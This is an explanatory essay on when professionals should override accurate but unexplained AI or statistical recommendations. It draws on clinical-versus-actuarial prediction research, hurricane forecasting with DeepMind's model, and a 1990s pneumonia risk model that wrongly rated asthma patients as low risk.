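# Whether to override AI recommendations that cannot be explained to the people they affect

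## What an override is and when it improves decisions

Many people who make decisions about others' lives now use statistical models. Doctors use them to estimate which patients will get worse, judges to estimate which defendants will miss a hearing, and banks to estimate who will repay a loan. An override is a decision to act against a model's recommendation, made by a person or body with the authority to do so. The decision is often easy because the professional can see the mistake, such as a wrongly entered age. It is difficult when a model with a good track record (its measured accuracy on past cases of the same kind) recommends something surprising and nobody present can say why. A doctor in that position can act on advice she can't explain to the patient or follow her own judgment, which may well be less accurate.

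People often use "the algorithm" to mean either a prediction or a recommendation. A prediction states how likely an outcome is, such as a 12% chance that a patient will need surgery. A recommendation applies a rule or value judgment to the prediction to advise an action, such as admitting every patient whose risk is above 5%. Someone had to choose that 5% threshold, and would have had to even if the prediction were more accurate. The decision comes after both, and a human makes it where overriding is possible.

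The person making the final decision may want something different from whoever set up the model. In the hiring example in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), a company's software recommends which applicants to hire and a manager decides. The manager may have private information, meaning facts about the case that the software lacks, but may also have preferences that the company doesn't share. The company would have trouble telling a manager who corrects the software's errors from one who hires friends, because both override its recommendations.

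A model is opaque when people can't find out why it gave its output. In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell (2016) traced opacity to secrecy, lack of training and complexity. A company or agency may keep a model's workings secret to protect a product or to stop people gaming the model. Most people can't read code even when it is public. A complex model may combine thousands of inputs in ways that match no human line of reasoning, so that even its own engineers can't follow a particular output. A court order can end secrecy and a trained adviser can make up for a layperson's lack of training, but neither helps much with complexity. The main alternative to a model that is too complex to follow is an interpretable one, which is simple enough that a person can see how each input changes the output.

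### Formulas against professionals

The case against overriding models predates modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether professionals or formulas more accurately predict what people will do. He limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend if paroled. Both sides had to have the same information, so that they differed only in whether they combined it by fixed calculation or informal judgment. In the studies Meehl could find, the formulas were seldom worse and often much better.

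The earliest of those studies used very simple arithmetic. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, giving one point for each factor in his favour. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one offended again. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts how Burgess then compared his tally with two prison psychiatrists. Among the men it marked as likely violators, the tally was right 51% of the time, against 30% for one psychiatrist and 51% for the other. The tally also classified every man, while the psychiatrists left some as uncertain. Burgess's formula was simple and readable, so Meehl's result counts against overriding such formulas as much as opaque ones.

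William Grove and colleagues later pooled 136 such comparisons in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), counting small differences in accuracy as ties. By Recht's figures, the formula was more accurate in 46% of the comparisons, the professional in just under 6%, and the two were about even in the other 48%. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions and found similar results, with the formula ahead in 52%, the professional in 10%, and the two comparable in 38%. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout generalized this pattern into a "Golden Rule" that, given the same evidence, formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts, and typically more so.

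Newer reviews in medicine are much less lopsided. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with models at predicting the course of an illness. The models had a median score of 0.73 for discrimination, the ability to rank patients who will have the outcome above those who won't, and the doctors had 0.71. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of 124 comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the doctors and 58 showed no significant difference. The models were better calibrated, meaning that outcomes they gave a 20% chance happened closer to 20% of the time, but only four studies compared calibration. Nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias.

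Diagnosis looks similar. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found that rules and doctors missed about the same share of cases in 36 of 46 comparisons. In emergency departments, according to *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, early-warning scores did not clearly outperform the judgment of triage staff. One likely reason is that a doctor at the bedside has information that the score doesn't use, so Meehl's condition of equal information isn't met. Although formulas beat professionals in general, a doctor needs a particular score's track record to judge whether it beats her.

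Recht argues that Meehl's terms for comparing formulas with professionals nearly guarantee that the formula wins. Under those terms, every forecast is scored against what happened, and the scores are averaged. People with identical data must get identical forecasts, so the average splits into groups, one for each combination of data. Within a group, the best forecast depends only on r, the share of people for whom the outcome occurred. If the score is the squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, the best forecast for everyone in the group is p = r. A formula built on plenty of past cases comes close to r, provided the future resembles the past. A professional with the same data who forecasts anything other than r will do worse on average.

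The proviso is serious because, as Recht notes, medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within years. The argument also requires equal data, an agreed way of scoring, and a willingness to judge by averages. An override may be right when one of these conditions fails.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known example of unequal data. An actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should lower the estimate to nearly zero. A broken-leg case is one in which a rare, decisive fact missing from the model's data justifies departing from its prediction.

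Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at spotting such facts, but he wouldn't take their word for it. He ended his book by writing that "always the actuary will have the final word." In his view, if a clinician says that a patient is different, somebody should count how often the clinician has been right when saying so, and ignore the clinician if that record is worse than the table's.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to test, across many cases, whether experts use relevant information that an algorithm lacks. It studies 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. The standard Glasgow-Blatchford score for these patients adds up points for nine items, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The score leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more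 likely, but a doctor can ask about them.

The test pairs patients with identical values on all nine items and swaps the doctors' decisions within some of the pairs. If the doctors used only those nine items, a swap should help about as often as it hurts. With 1,000 pairs, 42 of the possible swaps made the decisions worse and 2 made them better, so the doctors were using real information that no formula based on the nine items could capture. Yet a simple cut-off on the score gave more right answers than the doctors did, 79% against 55%. Having useful private information evidently doesn't guarantee better decisions overall, although the 55% figure is more favorable to the doctors than it looks.

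A similar test found similar signs in college advising. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines advisers at Georgia State University who worked alongside an early-warning system. It estimates that about two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the system lacked, and the advisers' notes mention money trouble and personal circumstances, among other things. The test checks for something that expert targeting requires, but finding it doesn't prove that the targeting was expert.

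### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a professional reverses 100 of its answers. If she picks the 100 at random, she will on average reverse 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which lowers the number of right answers to 740, or 74%. To break even, she must pick 50 wrong answers among her 100 reversals, which is 2.5 times the model's overall error rate of 20%. She improves on the model alone only if more than half of her reversals correct errors.

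Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right, which is hard to achieve when the model is usually right. If a model is right 80% of the time, a professional who reverses 10% of its recommendations and is right in 40% of those cases is twice as good as chance at finding its errors, but she still lowers accuracy to 78%. If the model is right 95% of the time, she has to be ten times as good as chance just to break even. She will also remember the patients she saved, and may never hear about the ones for whom the model had been right. Without a record of overrides and their outcomes, like those researchers have assembled for American judges who depart from risk scores, nobody can tell whether her overrides help.

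Group averages alone can sometimes limit how many professionals could do at least as well as a fixed rule. Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, consider a patient whose doctor departs from the treatment that did best in a trial. Suppose that, compared with treating no one, treating everyone improves average outcomes by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while doctors using their own judgment improve them by only 0.05. Then at most 0.05/0.25, or 20%, of patients can be seeing a doctor who does at least as well as treating everyone. Those patients' outcomes improve by at least 0.25 on average, so a larger share would raise the overall average above 0.05 unless other doctors did worse than treating no one. Shahn and Stensrud assume that none do, and that doctors with different habits see similar patients. "Treat everyone" is a much blunter rule than a model's advice, but a patient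 whose doctor overrides a model faces the same problem. If ordinary care beats both arms of the trial, however, following the doctors gives better results on average than following the treatment that did best in the trial.

People may override at the wrong moments. In the experiments in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants forecast demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to take a weighted average of their own number and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had useful private information. As a result, they relied too much on the algorithm when they had such information and too little when they didn't, which raised their errors by 20% to 61%.

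Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a model even though it does better than the human alternative, especially after seeing it err. Researchers disagree about how common this is. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, and they cite earlier work in which people kept this preference after seeing the system make a mistake.

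A high override rate doesn't by itself show aversion. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts in studies cited by *Learning from Disagreement* (2026). Those rates may be about right if most of the alerts are false alarms, but if clinicians are dismissing alerts because they are tired of them, some of the overrides will be dangerous.

The broadest evidence comes from experiments that compare people, AI and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 such experiments and found that the combination did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when the human was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, found that people with AI outperformed people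 without it by about half a standard deviation, but fell about a third of a standard deviation short of the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects come from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. Some experiments also did not give people a plain choice between following the AI and overriding it. Still, where the AI is better than the person, giving the person the last word seems more likely to reduce the AI's accuracy than to improve it.

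### When one mistake is worse than the other

All this counts every mistake as equal, which in medicine is rarely so. Let q be the chance, given everything the professional knows, that the model's advice is wrong in this case. Let L_o be the loss from overriding good advice and L_m the loss from following bad advice. Following the model then carries an expected loss of q × L_m, and overriding it an expected loss of (1 − q) × L_o. Overriding is the better choice when

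q > L_o / (L_o + L_m).

With equal losses the threshold is one half, which is the 50 in 100 from before.

Suppose the score marks a patient with gut bleeding as safe to send home, and that sending home someone who needs treatment is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital stay. The figure of 19 is invented, and a real hospital would have to debate it. Then L_o is 1, L_m is 19 and the threshold is 1/20, so the doctor should keep the patient in if she sees more than a 5% chance that the advice is wrong. If the score recommends admission instead, L_o is 19 and L_m is 1, and she should send the patient home only if she is more than 95% sure that the advice is wrong.

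This also explains the doctors' 55% accuracy in the study by Alur and colleagues. They admitted 86% of patients when about 42% turned out to need it, so many of their decisions counted as errors, but they missed only about 1% of the patients who needed care. Admitting only patients who score above 7 was 79% accurate but missed 27% of those who needed care. The published rates imply that roughly 19% of the patients sent home under this rule would have needed care. Given the stakes above, a doctor ought to override every discharge the rule recommends, so it would make more sense to change the rule.

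American and international guidelines set the cut-off much lower, treating only patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to discharge. On the same data, about 4% of patients discharged under that rule needed care. That is just under the 5% threshold, so the advice stands for an ordinary patient, and only something particular, such as a prescription for blood thinners, would change the decision. Both cut-offs use the same score and differ only in the recommendation based on it.

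*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes the choice of treatment in the same way: one treatment becomes better than another once the chance of illness passes a threshold set by the patient's welfare. The paper criticizes clinical researchers for usually treating prediction as a goal in itself rather than a step towards that choice. In practice, the hard part of using the formula is estimating q. The professional can start with the model's past error rate for advice of this kind, but she then has to judge how far the facts of the case should change that estimate, and if she is overconfident she will change it too much.

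### Three grounds for overriding

**The model lacks a fact.** This includes the broken leg and cases in which the world has changed since the data was collected. The arithmetic applies in full here because the professional claims to do better at the model's own task, and others can check that claim by counting errors. An explanation can help by showing which inputs went into the score. The doctor can then see that the score leaves out the blood thinners but already includes low blood pressure, so she shouldn't count the blood pressure again. She doesn't need to understand how the model combines the inputs. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used, while the rest stayed a black box, cut their prediction error by 25%.

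**The model serves the wrong aim.** A model can predict very well and still lead to bad advice, because its designers chose the wrong outcome to predict or put the cut-off in the wrong place. For example, tuning a bleeding score to give the most correct answers counts a missed bleed and an unnecessary hospital stay as equally bad. A good track record doesn't answer this objection, because it measures success at the disputed aim. Overriding one recommendation does little when the same fault affects all of them. Someone with authority over the rule needs to change it, and it isn't obvious that this should be the individual doctor or manager, whose own aims may be worse than the designers'. It helps to have a plain statement of what the model predicts, where the cut-off lies and who chose it. The designers can provide this for even the most complex model, so if it is missing, the reason is more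 likely secrecy than complexity.

**The people affected are owed reasons they can't get.** Suppose an accurate model with a sound aim leads to someone being refused treatment or parole, and nobody can tell them why. That person has lost the means of contestation, which is a challenge to the inputs, reasoning or aim behind a decision. They can't point out that the diagnosis in their file is wrong if they don't know that it mattered. Recht makes a related point at the end of his paper, after explaining why the formula does better on average. He observes that the people a decision affects care more about its effect on them than about the average, and that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that the averages leave out. He warns against carelessly removing their discretion to do so.

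But Meehl, in Recht's account, defined clinical judgment as informal, and clinicians often can't explain it clearly either. Replacing an unexplained recommendation with an unexplained hunch gives the patient no more reasons and possibly a worse result. So the lack of an explanation is a reason to override only where the human decision would come with reasons that the patient can examine. Even then, how much accuracy to give up for those reasons is a value judgment that no track record can settle.

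An explanation helps a professional who knows a fact the AI lacked make a better decision, but a person refused treatment is owed one. It is therefore more important that the patient's explanation be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output and doesn't just sound plausible. A patient given a plausible but false reason will spend the appeal disputing something that had no bearing on the refusal.

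## Hurricane forecasting with a model that gives no reasons

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts hurricanes and tropical storms in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Every six hours it predicts each storm's track (the path its center will take over the next five days) and intensity (the strength of its winds). Coastal officials rely on these forecasts when deciding whether to tell people to evacuate. Since June 2025 the center's forecasters have also consulted AI models. The best of these, built by Google DeepMind, has lately predicted tracks more accurately on average than the center's own forecasts, and neither the forecasters nor the developers can fully explain why.

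### Equations and learned patterns

A physics-based model starts from measurements of the atmosphere and solves, step by step, the equations for how air and heat move. If it forecasts that a storm will turn north, a forecaster can look for the cause in the same output. She might find that the area of high pressure steering the storm weakens on the second day, and she can check over the next few hours whether it is weakening. She can't follow all the arithmetic, and these models approximate processes too small for their grids, but the equations link the turn to the change in pressure.

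DeepMind's model learned from past weather instead. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature*, the developers trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can now see 1,000 possible outcomes for each storm. It also predicts the weather around the storm, but it links that weather to the storm's path through patterns learned in training, not through an equation. *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, a slide presentation by the center's John Cangialosi, rates AI models as good for track and intensity but not for analyzing a storm's environment, where a forecaster would look for causes.

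In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry calls AI models a "black box" because forecasters don't know why the models get a forecast right or wrong. DeepMind has published its model's code and trained network, so secrecy isn't the obstacle. Experts had thought that predicting intensity required a very fine grid, because a storm's strength depends on small-scale processes around its core. The model predicts intensity with data points 28 km apart, and Google DeepMind says how it does this is an open research question.

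### Two seasons of results

The *Nature* paper tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024 and found that its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The center's official forecast is a harder standard, usually better than any single model because specialists draw on many of them. The center's own review of 2025, by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, scores the official forecast and the models on the same storms at the same times. In each cell below, the official forecast's average error comes first and DeepMind's second. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.15 ordinary miles) and intensity errors in knots.

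| Days ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 2 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 3 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 4 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 5 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

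DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast almost everywhere. The review calls its short-range advantage in the Atlantic slight, but at three days its average error was 18% smaller. On intensity, the two were close in the Atlantic, and the official forecast was consistently better in the eastern Pacific. The center's track figures for 2025 contradict Hogsett's statement, in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, that the official forecast surpasses any individual model.

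The model kept its lead in forecasting storm tracks in 2026. Lowry reports in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that through September 6 the model's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, and its intensity forecasts were about as accurate. Those figures include no Atlantic hurricane, because the season's first, Isaias, formed in October. Much of the lead probably came from the eastern Pacific, where the model also had its largest long-range lead in 2025.

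Isaias followed the same pattern. Conventional models at first had the storm heading for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's had it heading from the start for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. The center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength more accurately, as the center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros.

### How forecasters combine the models

The specialist on duty has about three hours from the start of each six-hour cycle to issue a forecast. Some physics-based models take longer than that to run, so the center uses their previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position and strength. Software then combines the models into "consensus" forecasts. The simplest is a plain average, while a more elaborate one, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and corrects for its usual biases. The center added DeepMind's model to some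 of these blends in 2026.

A blend of forecasts can be more accurate than any single forecast in it. Suppose one model typically misses by 60 miles and another by 80 (both figures are invented). If their errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average of the two forecasts typically misses by ½√(60² + 80²), or 50 miles. But if both models tend to miss in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, the average misses by about 68 miles, and a forecaster would do better to use the first model alone. Hogsett says that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors. That is a reason to keep a less accurate model in the blend, though not necessarily to give it equal weight.

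The specialist doesn't have to accept the blend. Dan Brown, who heads operations at the center, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that single models can "wildly flip" between cycles, so specialists use their experience to judge which ones best capture a given storm. They also study live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's structure, which Brown says an algorithm doesn't do. That analysis gives the specialist information the model lacks. Overrides are rarely all-or-nothing, because she can move the forecast part of the way towards a model.

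### Whether departing from the model helped

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, is the best-documented case. Michigan Public (2025) reported that models disagreed about the storm's path a week before landfall, and that DeepMind's model predicted both the path and the Category 5 strength, the highest on the scale. As Melissa approached, a National Hurricane Center forecaster noted that it reached Category 5 in roughly 40 of the model's 50 scenarios. The forecaster was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was uncertain, and predicted landfall at the upper end of Category 4. Melissa came ashore as a Category 5, as the model had predicted.

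Over the whole storm, though, the forecasters predicted strength more accurately than the model did. Brad Reinhart, a senior specialist at the center, shows in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that the official intensity forecasts for Melissa had smaller errors than all the models up to four days ahead. The center gave Jamaica almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. The model may also have contributed to that warning, since *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) says that AI forecasts made the center's staff more confident about issuing aggressive predictions of strength.

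The same preview covers all the Atlantic storms of 2025 that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day. The official forecasts correctly predicted more of these episodes than any model available at the time, including DeepMind's. They also scored better on a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses, so the forecasters weren't just predicting rapid strengthening more often. Human judgment seems to have improved the forecasts in these difficult cases.

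Forecasters would have predicted storm tracks more accurately on average by issuing DeepMind's forecast unchanged. This matches the experiments in which people who could overrule a more accurate AI made the results worse. Forecasters were still learning in 2025 how much to rely on the model, so the averages can't show how much of the gap came from deliberate departures from its forecasts, but the gap remained in 2026.

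Some of it may also be intentional. Lowry explains that the center gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't swing every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official one moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error doesn't measure steadiness, so the forecaster is partly pursuing an aim that the model isn't scored on.

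### Why the record counts for so much here

A five-day forecast can be marked five days later. The center issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic and 298 for the eastern Pacific in 2025, most of them covering several times ahead, and the National Hurricane Center publishes a database of its forecast errors going back to 1970. It also adjusts for easy and difficult storms by comparing each forecast with a very simple one, based only on the storm's current motion and on how past storms behaved. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast reduces that baseline's error:

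skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

In 2025, the baseline's three-day forecasts for the Atlantic missed by an average of 293.5 nautical miles. The official forecast had a skill of 72%, meaning that its average error was 72% smaller than the baseline's, and DeepMind's model had a skill of 77%.

A hurricane forecast doesn't change where the storm goes, so when a specialist overrides a model, anyone can check afterwards which forecast was closer. That check is often impossible when a doctor overrides a model.

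The record is much thinner for the storms that matter most. The five-day figures for 2025 are based on 59 Atlantic forecasts and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and many of these are forecasts of the same storm made six hours apart. DeepMind's model wasn't available for the first two Atlantic storms of the year or the first five in the eastern Pacific. No hurricane made landfall in the United States that year. The model did well on Melissa, which tied the Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall, but one storm is little evidence of how it will do on the next. Patterns learned from past storms may not hold for a hurricane stronger than any yet recorded, while physical laws still would, even if a physics-based model only approximates them.

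A good record also doesn't carry over from one model to another. The AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than simple historical averages. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, by the model's developers Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), describes a persistent tendency among AI models to underestimate storm strength. Their correction cut the errors to about a third in tests on 2025 storms. DeepMind's record, too, comes from particular versions of its model. Developers can update AI models within weeks, and the earlier record only partly applies to each new version.

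### Whether reliability is enough

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that a reliable algorithm can deserve trust without an explanation. They are writing about medicine, but their position, computational reliabilism, is general. It holds that a person is justified in believing a result if the process behind it usually gives true results, even if she can't say how it works. People already rely on their eyesight and memory this way. Evidence of reliability can come from testing, checks that small changes don't upset the results, a history of successes and failures, and the expertise that went into the system.

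DeepMind's model does well on most of this. Its weakest point is probably stability, since its forecast track for Lowell varied a lot from run to run. A more general difficulty is that a process is reliable only for some class of cases, and someone has to choose the class. The model has a good record of predicting the tracks of Atlantic storms in general, but hardly any record with Category 5 hurricanes about to hit a large island. Melissa belonged to both classes, and reliabilism alone doesn't settle which one the forecaster should have used.

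Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, take the opposite view and argue that, other things being equal, the default should be not to deploy an opaque system. Their main example is the military, where such a system may misidentify a target in ways its users couldn't have foreseen. They allow exceptions where a system clearly improves outcomes, streamlines a process or reduces the inputs needed. Later they are stricter, saying that users who only partly understand a system should rely on it only as a last resort, when every other option is worse and would wear down their capacity to judge well.

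The center's actions fit the default if it is read as a rule about the burden of proof. The center tested the AI models before using them for operational decisions, treated 2025 as an experimental season, and added DeepMind's model to its blends the next year. This caution meant less accurate forecasts in 2025, when the official three-day tracks in the Atlantic were off by 15 nautical miles more than DeepMind's. But nobody could have been sure in advance that DeepMind's model would do better, and the European model shows the risk of assuming that a model good at one task is good at another.

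The last-resort version is much harder to defend here. Forecasters had working physics-based models and weren't overwhelmed, so under that rule they should have accepted worse forecasts rather than use DeepMind's model, even after it had proved accurate. Wood and Rebera's case is stronger where an opaque system acts by itself, or where nobody will learn for years whether it was right. In the forecast center, a specialist reviews every output and can soon check it against what the storm did.

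Durán and Jongsma hold that good grounds for believing a result are necessary but not sufficient for acting on it, so people still have to deliberate about what to do even when a model is reliable. An accurate track forecast doesn't determine who should leave home, or how large a chance of flooding justifies the disruption.

### What residents need explained

A family deciding whether to leave needs to know what the wind and water could do to their home, how soon, and how likely the forecast is to be wrong. Explaining the neural network would not tell them any of this. Neither would explaining the equations in a physics-based model, which forecasters have never had to do for the public. Cangialosi makes a similar point in his slides, where he shows DeepMind's forecast for Melissa and asks the audience whether it answers their questions and gives them enough information to make decisions.

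The center already uses its past errors to show residents how uncertain a forecast is. The cone on its maps shows where the storm's center will probably go, and the cone's width is based on those errors. For each time ahead, forecasters draw a circle large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the previous five years. In the Atlantic in 2026, the circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles for three days ahead and 200 for five days ahead. A resident who knows this can expect the storm's center to end up outside the circle about one time in three, whichever models went into the forecast. She also needs to know that dangerous weather can reach well beyond the cone.

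The forecast also differs from a parole or loan decision because it uses no facts about her, so there is no mistake in a file for her to correct. She may well want to challenge the evacuation order, perhaps because the boundary of the zone looks arbitrary or because she has no car. The officials who drew the boundary can explain it to her without understanding DeepMind's model.

Forecasters can also explain their own part in the result, and they do so plainly in the discussions the National Hurricane Center publishes with its forecasts. In the one quoted above, the forecaster described what the DeepMind scenarios showed and explained why the forecast did not fully follow them. In another, the forecaster wrote that it made no practical difference whether Melissa reached Jamaica as a Category 4 or a Category 5, because either could cause catastrophic wind damage. For someone deciding whether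 to leave, that was more useful than knowing how the model had arrived at Category 5.

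## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that implied asthma made a patient less likely to die, though doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The researchers then abandoned their most accurate model, a neural network, because they couldn't read it to check for similar mistakes. The model's advice could have changed the outcomes it predicted by affecting patients' treatment.

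### Deciding who could go home

Hospital care for a pneumonia patient cost 18 to 28 times as much as care at home, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). Patients with mild cases are usually more comfortable at home too, so the researchers wanted to find as many as possible who didn't need a hospital bed.

Their first data came from 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of these patients died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes eight kinds of model, which the team built using 9,847 of the patients and tested on the other 4,352. The models could use 46 facts from the first two days in hospital, including age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings.

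The team counted deaths among the patients each model marked as likely survivors. When each model marked about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died. The network was among the best, with two deaths among the roughly 870 patients it rated safest, but all eight models were within one percentage point of one another. The team estimated that it would take about 450,000 patients, on average, to reliably tell one of the other models from logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each risk factor by a weight and adds up the results.

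One of the eight methods searched the records for if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. When the program was set to count a death among "low-risk" patients as 30 times worse than an unnecessary hospital stay, its rules marked 35% of the test patients as low risk, and 1% of those died, which was the rate the project's doctors wanted. As with the bleeding score, the most useful version wasn't the most accurate. These rules classified only 45% of all patients correctly, against 90% for rules that counted both mistakes equally.

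### The asthma rule

Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, told the story of the asthma rule two decades later. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule reflected a real pattern. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than average. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The 2015 paper gives no figures for how many went to intensive care or how much their death rate fell, and the project's papers from 1995 and 1997 don't mention the rule.

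The team inferred, without looking inside the network, that it must have learned the asthma pattern too because it was trained on the same patients. They knew several ways to remove the pattern, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they decided against using the network because it might have learned other patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

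How much accuracy they gave up depends on the comparison. Caruana and colleagues report that on one set of patients the network scored 0.86 for discrimination (ranking patients by risk) and logistic regression scored 0.77. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the gap was only about 0.02. The larger gap matches the results in the 2005 paper by Cooper and colleagues, which used a second group of 2,287 patients. In that paper, logistic regression scored 0.83 when the team built it from 1,200 patients but 0.77 when they used 1,601, perhaps because of how they selected its inputs. A set of 35 readable rules scored 0.851 and the network scored 0.863, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. So on those patients the team could have used a readable model with almost no loss of accuracy.

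### Risk in hospital and risk at home

The models estimated a patient's chance of dying given the care that similar patients had received. If x stands for the facts about a patient and t for the treatment, that chance is

P(death | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × P(death | x, t).

Suppose that 90% of asthma patients go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and the other 10% go to an ordinary ward, where 15% die. Overall, 6% die, well below the average of 11%. Suppose also that 25% would die if doctors sent them home. (Only the 11% is a real figure.) A model trained on these records would predict a 6% risk of death for asthma patients, but a doctor deciding whether to send one home needs to know the 25% risk of death without hospital care.

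The model accurately predicts what will happen to patients under the usual care, which is not what the doctor needs to know. Caruana notes that the model would suit a health insurer, which presumably wants that prediction, but would need repair before a hospital used it for admissions.

Testing the models on the other 4,352 patients couldn't expose the problem, because hospitals had treated those patients the same way. If an asthma patient survived after intensive care, the model's low-risk rating counted as correct, even though the model would have sent her home. Correcting the model would probably have lowered its score on this test.

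The researchers knew about the weakness in general terms. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that they were assuming a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had made the same point in 1995. The assumption was badly wrong for asthma patients.

For the second group of patients, which included people whom doctors had treated at home, the team now counted severe complications and intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock as bad outcomes. An asthma patient who went to intensive care with respiratory failure would therefore no longer count as a good outcome. This change would partly fix the asthma problem, in an opaque model as much as in a readable one, though the 2005 paper doesn't present it as a solution. It wouldn't help with patients who went to intensive care as a precaution and did well.

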